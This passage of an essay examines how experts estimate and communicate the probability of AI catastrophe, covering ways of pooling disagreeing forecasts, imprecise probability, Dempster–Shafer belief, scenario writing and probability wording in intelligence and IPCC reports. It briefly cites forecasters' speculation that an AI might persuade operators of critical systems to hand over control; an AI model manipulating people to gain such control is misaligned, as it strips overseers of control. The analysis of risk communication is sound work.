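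When people have each checked an argument and agree with it, their agreement is still some evidence that it has no obvious flaw, but much weaker evidence than their number suggests. It gives an expert who disagrees a reason to be less sure, but only a weak reason to adopt the majority's figure.

### Why modesty does not fix a number

Suppose the expert at 0.1% accepts one opponent at 25% as a full peer. The advice to "meet in the middle" still doesn't determine what the new estimate should be. Elga notes that his view does not in general require simple averaging, and Jehle and Fitelson's *What is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) shows that several obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise are untenable.

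The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 12.6%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75}} \approx 0.0183, \qquad \frac{0.0183}{1 + 0.0183} \approx 1.8\%$$

Using odds avoids an inconsistency. The geometric means of the probabilities themselves are 1.6% for catastrophe and 86.6% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.

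The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the two experts is right but can't tell which. The risk then has an even chance of being 25%, which accounts for nearly all of the 12.6%. The geometric mean makes sense if you think both experts are reading the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by some factor, and is as likely to have overestimated it as underestimated it.

Each method handles very low estimates awkwardly. If the sceptic's estimate drops from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, even though the estimate is a thousand times lower. The geometric mean falls from 1.8% to about 0.06%. One very low estimate can therefore reduce it almost without limit, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

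The methods also treat new evidence differently. The philosopher Alastair Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, criticises Elga's framework because the result can depend on whether people first take account of each other or first take account of the new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't:

| Method | Combine first, then update | Update first, then combine |
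|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 59% | 39% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

If one of the experts is right, the correct answer is 59%. The worried expert gave the new evidence a higher probability than the sceptic did, so seeing it raises the chance that the worried expert is right from 50% to about 76%. Anyone who updates each expert's estimate first and then weights the two equally leaves out this change.

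Englander wonders whether splitting the question into parts would help, but doing so produces still more answers. In the earlier four-step example, one person's 70% for each step comes to 24% overall, and another's 20% for each comes to 0.16%. Averaging the totals gives about 12%, which assumes that whoever is right about one step is right about all four. Averaging at each step gives 45% per step, or about 4% overall, which assumes that the two are equally likely to be right about each step, regardless of who is right about the others. Deferring to the first person on two steps and to the second on the other two gives about 2%.

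Sometimes any average of two people's estimates is wrong. Lewis borrows an example in which two coins are tossed out of sight. One person learns that the first coin landed heads, and another learns that the second did. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Either would have reported 0% after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's estimates, they should both be certain that both coins are heads. Averaging suits people who have the same evidence. Experts roughly share the published arguments about AI, but some company researchers have also seen unpublished results.

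An expert who says "about 12%, after allowing for my colleagues' views" is reporting a choice of how to combine estimates as well as a judgement about AI. If the expert also gave the original estimates and named the method, others could see how much of the 12% comes from the judgement and how much from the method.

### Reporting two figures

Modesty causes a further problem when many people practise it because, as Lewis points out, people who report estimates they have already adjusted towards one another double-count some opinions. Suppose three experts' own reasoning leads to 25%, 0.1% and 0.1%, an average of 8.4%. The second hears the first's estimate and reports the midpoint between it and their own, 12.55%. The third averages those two reported figures with their own 0.1% and also gets 12.55%. A journalist who polls all three hears 25%, 12.55% and 12.55%, and gets an average of 16.7%.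 This is about twice the average of their own views, because the first expert has two thirds of the influence instead of one third. The reported estimates are also closer together than the experts' own, so the journalist might wrongly report a growing consensus.

Lewis's remedy is for experts to distinguish between two probabilities. The probability "by my lights" comes from the expert's own reading of the evidence, while the probability "all things considered" also takes into account what others think. In the online discussion of Lewis's essay, one reader suggested a third, intermediate probability that allows for possible mistakes in the expert's own reasoning but not for other people's opinions.

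Separate figures also make it easier to defend an unpopular view. A researcher can argue for 25% and still admit that the best estimate is lower, given how many informed people disagree. This matters because, as Lewis admits, nobody would find the experts' mistakes if everyone simply deferred. Another reader of the essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one after another. The more each person deferred to the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The simulation is unpublished, but the result is unsurprising, since people who mostly repeat the average add little information of their own.

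Lewis thinks the first figure is usually the more useful one to publish, because others can combine it with their own. That is right for a survey, but a minister who consults only one adviser has no other estimates to combine it with, and so also needs the second figure, clearly labelled. The IDEA protocol collects something close to both figures in its two rounds of private estimates, but the first is lost if the organisers publish only the second. Polls on AI risk usually ask for a single probability, so people who average the answers can't tell how many of them already take other people's opinions into account.

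## Should deep uncertainty be stated as a single probability?

An expert who reports one figure "by my lights" and another "all things considered" still gives each as a single probability. Some critics object to giving even one such number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any probability of human extinction from AI, because nobody has a sound way to estimate it.

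### The case against a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, for example, would place a heavy burden on some people. So whoever supplies the probability behind such a policy must be able to justify it to a sceptic. They know of only three ways to do that, and think all of them fail here.

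One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

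Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, although none has struck with catastrophic force in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is unreliable and doesn't bear on loss of control.

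The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models, mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, participants speculated that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A good track record could justify trusting a forecaster's guess, but no forecaster has a record that would justify trusting a guess about extinction.

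The stakes make the problem worse. If a policymaker multiplies even a 1% probability by billions of deaths, the result seems to justify stopping AI development altogether, even though the probability is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in principle. They would use forecasts of AI's economic effects, for example, and largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities.

### Why the critics can't avoid guessing either

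Katja Grace of AI Impacts responds to this kind of criticism by pointing out that policy already relies on guesses. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes down a number. She would rather governments used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

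Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A government that considers only these sums and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 0.1%. This arithmetic shows which side of 0.1% the government is betting on, but it doesn't show that anyone has a well-founded estimate or give the people who would pay for the safeguard a reason to accept it. Grace herself thinks researchers' answers should more often prompt further analysis than action on the exact figures.

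Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Someone who called an invasion "a real possibility" throughout would have been right, but nobody could have told whether they were getting more worried. Even for extinction, others can at least ask an expert why their probability rose from 5% to 20%.

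The most awkward objection came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who pointed out that uncertainty weakens claims of safety as well as claims of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That is itself a forecast, with no better reference class than the forecasts they criticise. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make a lack of evidence for danger evidence of safety.

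Another reader pointed out that any probability, high or low, depends on what people do about the danger. If governments were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that wouldn't mean nobody needs to prepare. Scientists can leave the human response out when they calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but AI has no obvious "do nothing" case to start from, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Experts can partly address this by giving a separate probability for each policy, much as the panel of 272 experts rated risks with and without new safeguards.

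Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare number can't justify a costly restriction. But that is mainly a reason to publish the evidence and reasoning along with the number, which they also recommend. It doesn't settle whether a single probability is the best way to express such deep uncertainty.

### Ranges and sets of probabilities

An expert who finds "3%" too exact can say "between 0.1% and 10%" instead. The theory of *imprecise probability* formalizes this by representing an opinion as the set of all probabilities that the evidence leaves open. If you had to give a single number, you might give 50% to heads both for a coin you have tossed a thousand times and for a bent coin you have never tossed. Ranges let you distinguish the two, because you could say "very close to 50%" for the first coin and "anywhere from 10% to 90%" for the bent one.

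The drawback of a range is that it can leave a choice undecided. Suppose that delaying a new AI model would prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe times 1,000 exceeds the loss from delaying.

| Cost of the delay | Probability at which it breaks even | Best choice if the range is 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | Delay |
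| 10 | 1% | Undecided |
| 200 | 20% | Don't delay |

In the first and last rows, the regulator can decide from the range alone, without settling the exact probability. In the middle row, delaying loses 9 on balance if the probability is 0.1% and gains 90 if it is 10%. The regulator then needs either a further rule, such as planning for the worst probability in the range, or a single number within it. One can defend indecision as honest, but it isn't neutral, because the model will be released if the regulator does nothing.

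A set of probabilities can hold information that separate ranges lose. Suppose an expert thinks a model's risk is between 1% and 10%, and that an outside audit would halve it, whatever it is. The range with the audit is 0.5% to 5%. The two ranges overlap, so someone who saw only the ranges might doubt that the audit helps. But the expert's set pairs each probability without the audit to half that probability with it, such as 10% to 5%, and the audit reduces the risk in every pair.

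Ranges can also change oddly in response to evidence. If an expert with a range of 0.1% to 10% learns something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the range becomes about 1% to 53%, which is much wider even though the expert has learned something important. If an expert tries to be as humble as possible by giving a range of 0% to 100%, no evidence could ever change it, because the range includes complete certainty in both directions and evidence can't shift complete certainty.

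### Distributions over uncertain steps

A range treats all the values inside it alike. If some seem more likely than others, an expert can give a probability distribution instead. This is especially informative if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong.

Take four steps, all of which must happen. For each one, suppose you think its chance is either 90% or 10%, with equal confidence in both, and that the four questions are unrelated. There are then sixteen equally likely combinations:

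| Steps with a 90% chance | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The mean risk is 6.25%, the same as if every step had a 50% probability. The median is 0.81%, about an eighth of that, because one unlikely step makes the whole product small and no other step can rise above 100% to compensate. Two thirds of the mean comes from the one combination in which every step is likely.

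In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates applied this reasoning using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Bates surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk, about six steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then used a computer to pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six, 5,000 times over. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%.

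As a probability of catastrophe, that figure is too low even if everything else in the model is right. If there were 1,600 planets, a hundred for each combination in the table, about 100 of them would suffer a catastrophe, which is 6.25%, not 0.81%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should therefore use the mean. Bates concedes that people can argue about the right average and cares more about the shape of the distribution. Even without the 1.6% figure, if the risk is probably very low but might be very high, it is valuable to find out which, and governments should prepare a different strategy for each case instead of one for a middling risk that may not exist.

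The result also depends on treating the steps as unrelated. If the same fact decides all four steps in the example, so that they are either all at 90% or all at 10%, the mean risk rises from 6.25% to about 33%. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain, and picking each answer from a different person removes that link. Bates admits that the method is very fragile in this respect.

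A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. The model covers only one AI system, and Bates acknowledges that containing one may not contain the next. If each of 50 systems carried an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 40%. Bates thinks the weakest premise is that a survey of people interested in AI risk can stand in for the risk itself. If all 42 respondents shared a mistake, it would affect all 5,000 runs of the simulation.

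### Belief and plausibility

In the May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, Lohn proposes a more radical change. The proposal uses *evidence theory*, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps ignorance separate from probability.

Of the three faces you have seen on Lohn's die, one has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

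- **How strongly does the evidence support a star?** You know of one star on six faces, so the answer is 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- **Could it be a star?** You know that two faces are blank, so at most four have stars, and the answer is 4/6, or 67%. This is *Plausibility*.
- **How likely is a star?** A third of the faces you have seen have one, so 1/3, or 33%, is a reasonable estimate.

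The evidence is 1/6 for a star and 2/6 for a blank, and the other 3/6 is ignorance, so a Belief of 17% in a star does not mean a Belief of 83% in a blank. For AI risk, Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet $[C, N, I]$ that adds up to 1, where $C$ is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, $N$ is certainty that it won't and $I$ is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is $C$, and its Plausibility is $C + I$.

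Triplets can show differences between experts that are lost in a single probability. In Lohn's scheme, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 25%. An expert who gives the first triplet knows everything relevant and considers catastrophe fairly implausible, while an expert who gives the second has almost no evidence either way. A minister would surely want to know which triplet was behind an estimate of 25%.

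Lohn then combines the judgments of two imaginary experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1.

If the remainders instead mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives:

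$$\begin{aligned}
\text{both for catastrophe:}\quad & 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03\\
\text{both against:}\quad & 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68\\
\text{conflict:}\quad & 0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.29
\end{aligned}$$

*Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also considers an analyst who regards each expert as only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of that expert's opinion to ignorance.

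| Meaning of the experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

So the same two opening statements can lead to a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. An analyst can narrow this range by asking the experts what they meant, but still has to choose a rule.

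Dempster's 4.2% may also look surprising because it is far below both experts' estimates. Lohn explains that each expert supplies independent evidence against catastrophe, and notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same number. But that is true only if both experts started at 50% and moved down to 15% and 20%. If they both started at 1%, a more natural starting point for a rare disaster, then each has found strong evidence *for* catastrophe, and the same theorem gives a combined probability of about 81%. Both calculations also require the experts' evidence to be independent, which is rarely true for AI risk. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends a different method, which gives a result between their estimates.

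The brief has a further problem in how it turns a triplet into a probability. Lohn uses

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

which leaves out ignorance altogether. Two other standard conversions do include it. One splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so that $p = C + I/2$. The other divides the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the Plausibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe.

| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split evenly | Ratio of Plausibilities |
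|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The last row is Lohn's own example of an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest. Lohn's formula turns this into complete certainty of catastrophe. It would do the same for an expert who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe and has no evidence against it. For the die, Lohn's 0.33 comes from assuming that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones, while 0.42 comes from assuming that each hidden face has a 50% chance of having a star.

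The choice of formula for turning a triplet into a probability affects Lohn's account of disagreement. According to the brief, sceptics at 0.1% and concerned experts at 25% could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in their evidence against it and their ignorance. Lohn's triplets for them are [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Splitting the ignorance evenly turns these into 25% and 50%, which shrinks the gap from 250-fold to twofold. Lohn's general point still holds, because other triplets with equal Belief would give 0.1% and 25% under the even split. But nobody can work out the triplet behind a published probability without choosing a formula and asking the expert at least one more question.

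Lohn acknowledges other limits, including that the rules for combining experts' estimates give different answers, none is always right, and some lead to paradoxes. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, while each gives 1% to a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts may estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. The main purpose of using Belief and Plausibility is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

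For that purpose, the most useful part of the brief is Lohn's advice that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This requires no formula, and the answers would immediately distinguish the two experts at 25%. Plausibility on its own could mislead, though, because it is close to 100% for anything that nobody has evidence against, which might include an alien landing. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures for AI to encourage more aggressive policy, but a high figure may reflect how little anyone knows rather than how dangerous AI is.

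### Harms that nobody has listed

All of these methods need a description of the harm before anyone can estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They want to move as many as possible out of the last group through a process they call *dark speculation*.

Their model is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, that spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened, but the story is detailed enough for them to work out the losses. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating procedure:

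1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all of these into an overall estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

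The expected yearly loss from each type of catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by the average damage. If the underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-enabled attack once in 500 years, with damage of $200 billion, that adds $400 million a year to the total. An analyst who looks only at past disasters would leave it out, though Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance that such an analyst thinks of the scenario anyway. If that chance is 25%, the analyst misses $300 million a year on average.

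Carpenter and colleagues present this as a proof that analysts who don't speculate underestimate the risk. But they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own figures and assume that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. They acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on losses from an event that hasn't happened. If the underwriters consistently exaggerate, more stories will make the total less accurate.

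Separating storytellers from underwriters is supposed to guard against this. A writer may get carried away by a frightening plot, but underwriters who didn't write it can still judge it wildly improbable. This works only if the underwriters are less anxious than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which one overestimated scenario pushes the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a technology.

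The procedure also does not estimate the risk from disasters no one has yet imagined, so the agency's total covers only disasters that have happened or that someone has described. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risk from those they haven't imagined. But a good scenario can be useful even if its estimated probability is badly wrong. For example, if an imagined attacker needs materials from a laboratory, security agencies can start monitoring laboratory supplies.

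Estimation is easier when people already know the steps that lead to the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimated the damage without AI from case studies and data on past attacks. In simplified form, each model is a multiplication:

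$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

If 200 attackers each make ten attempts, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $250,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high. Small changes that look harmless individually can therefore combine into a large one.

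Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate AI's effect in one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The simulation for that model drew all its values from one expert at a time, so it avoided mixing different people's answers, a problem that weakens Bates's result. For the other models, a language model played the experts and supplied the figures. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. Those systems are now well behind the frontier, but the models link risk to scores on two hacking tests, so researchers can update the estimates with newer scores.

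The experts still disagreed widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. One gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline. For the ransomware model, the human experts sometimes expected risk to increase by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree. An expert who thinks the total is too high can dispute the estimate for the number of attackers or the chance of success, and data on real attacks may eventually settle some of these disputes.

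## Which words and formats convey how sure an adviser is?

Few ministers will ever see an expert's probability distribution or Belief and Plausibility figures. They read a sentence in a briefing and have to guess how worried its writer was. American intelligence analysts discovered in the 1950s how badly readers can misjudge this, and climate scientists later developed a fuller remedy.

### "Serious possibility"

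In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the CIA board that had approved the sentence. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

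Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but soon saw that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

They also restricted the word "possible". Kent wanted to reserve it for important events whose odds nobody can estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans. Any horse in a ten-horse race could possibly win, but an analyst who can see that one has three legs should give its odds. The rule also barred phrases that strengthen or weaken the word, such as "serious possibility" or "just possible", because "possible" was meant only for events whose odds can't be estimated. Kent warned that the signal would stop working if analysts used it for trivial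 things.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well" because these hint at odds that nobody could defend if asked. Their better argument, which Kent accepted with regret, was that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. The table never became official in his time. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

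The US intelligence community eventually adopted Kent's idea, and its 2015 analytic standards tie seven sets of phrases to percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gave its authors a similar scale in its 2010 guidance.

| Phrase | Kent, 1964 | US intelligence, 2015 | IPCC, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
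| Very or highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | no separate band | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest band | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

American intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", but climate scientists do not. An adviser who writes "likely" without a number leaves even a well-trained reader unsure which scale applies.

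For AI catastrophe, the bigger problem is at the bottom of the table, where much of the argument takes place inside a single band. On the IPCC scale, 0.9% and one in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is nine thousand times the second. On the American scale, the 3% chance of extinction by AI that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament is "almost no chance", and there is no band for the superforecasters' 0.38%.

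Probability phrases can also make a severe risk sound negligible. An official scale calls a 5% chance "almost no chance", but few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. For very severe outcomes, experts should always give the number, with or without a phrase.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has a second scale because a probability doesn't show how much anyone knows. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of *confidence*, from very low to very high. Confidence can be high even when the outcome is close to a coin toss. A casino, for example, has very high confidence that red will come up slightly less than half the time in roulette.

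The two scales are easy to confuse, as this statement about AI shows when written both ways:

An adviser can state a likelihood, as in "It is very unlikely that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030," or a level of confidence, as in "We have low confidence that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030."

In the IPCC's language, "very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less, while "low confidence" means that the evidence is weak or the experts disagree, which is compatible with a probability of 1% or of 40%. Most people would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. A minister who reads "low confidence" as "low risk" will be reassured when the experts only meant that they were unsure. To prevent this confusion, US intelligence standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

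The IPCC's guidance expects authors to state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so a scientific panel that applied it to AI would give no likelihood for a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome that, but it would leave ministers to supply their own estimates. A panel could instead report what others have forecast and label it as such. For example, it could write, "The median expert on a forecasting panel said 1%, and our confidence in that figure is low," which would be true even if the 1% were badly wrong.

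Many AI experts rely on the same few arguments, so a rating of "high agreement" among them deserves less weight than it would among climate scientists who used different instruments.

### What readers make of it

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the panel's likelihood scale by asking 223 volunteers what probabilities the words conveyed in sentences from the reports. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the official meanings. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers also varied with their opinions about climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the official meanings, whatever their opinions.

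Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern in each. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better than the IPCC's usual practice of explaining its terms in a separate table, though many readers still gave answers outside the official range. Kent's supporters had wanted his table on the inside back cover of every intelligence estimate, but these results suggest that numbers in brackets in the text would have helped more.

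Readers' tendency to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant can cause large errors. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70% when the writer meant 90% thinks the finding is three times as likely to be false as the writer does. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 20% when the writer meant 1% overestimates the risk twentyfold.

Many advisers also worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit they are unsure. Guides to risk communication encourage this worry. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "aversion to uncertainty" among the public's habits, because people demand exact information that often doesn't exist.

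Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact such as an unemployment or migration figure, either alone or with a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

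Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people in several countries statistics about Covid-19. Including a numerical range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and had no effect on trust in the source. Follow-up studies found similarly small effects for forecasts and for statistics on other subjects. Saying only that "there is some uncertainty" sometimes reduced trust in both the number and the source. Unlike a range, this leaves readers to guess how wrong the number might be.

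The experiment closest to the AI problem is less encouraging. Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction included a best case and a worst case, but this gain disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. Honest experts on AI catastrophe nearly always have to add a similar caveat.

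None of these experiments involved a disaster that has never happened. The ranges came from data and established models, and they were narrow compared with "0.1% to 25%". We don't know whether a range that wide informs readers or just convinces them that the experts know nothing. We also don't know whether readers would treat a 1% risk differently if they knew the evidence for it was weak. The Effective Altruism Forum's review recommends testing messages on the intended audience before publishing them. A body that advises governments on AI could start cheaply by showing two versions of a key sentence to a few hundred officials.

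### The International AI Safety Report

No equivalent of the IPCC's guidance has become standard for AI. Ziosi and colleagues compiled a long list of unsolved problems in managing AI risk, but left out communication to keep the task manageable.

The two largest scientific reviews each express uncertainty in their own way. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025, with two shorter updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe evidence well. On biological weapons, for example, they specify what is unknown, which is how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back. Each section also lists gaps for researchers to fill. This gives readers much of the kind of information that the IPCC's evidence rating provides, though without its fixed terms.

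The executive summary and introduction are much weaker on likelihood. They define no scale and attach no probability to any of the risks. They also use "likely" for very different cases. General-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which is a forecast without a date. Safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is practically certain, since such incidents already happen. More than 100 experts helped produce the report, and if Kent's board is any guide, they could have accepted "likely" with very different odds in mind.

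The summary also says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. This covers nearly everything that could happen, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The full report adds four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. The introduction describes those as forecasts of capabilities, not of harm, so readers can learn more about what AI is likely to be able to do than about the chance that it will hurt anyone.

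Disagreement appears in the form "some experts think this, others think that". On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to make up for losses, while others expect a significant fall in employment and wages. The reader can't tell whether the economists are evenly split or only a handful take one side. The first edition's summary divided opinion on loss of control into three camps, from those who found it implausible to those who thought it likely, again without giving their sizes. The second edition's summary omits these camps and doesn't say how likely experts think loss of control is.

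Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* opens with the phrase "deeply uncertain". The quotation is accurate, but readers can't learn from it alone what is uncertain or how uncertain it is.

### The UN's scientific panel

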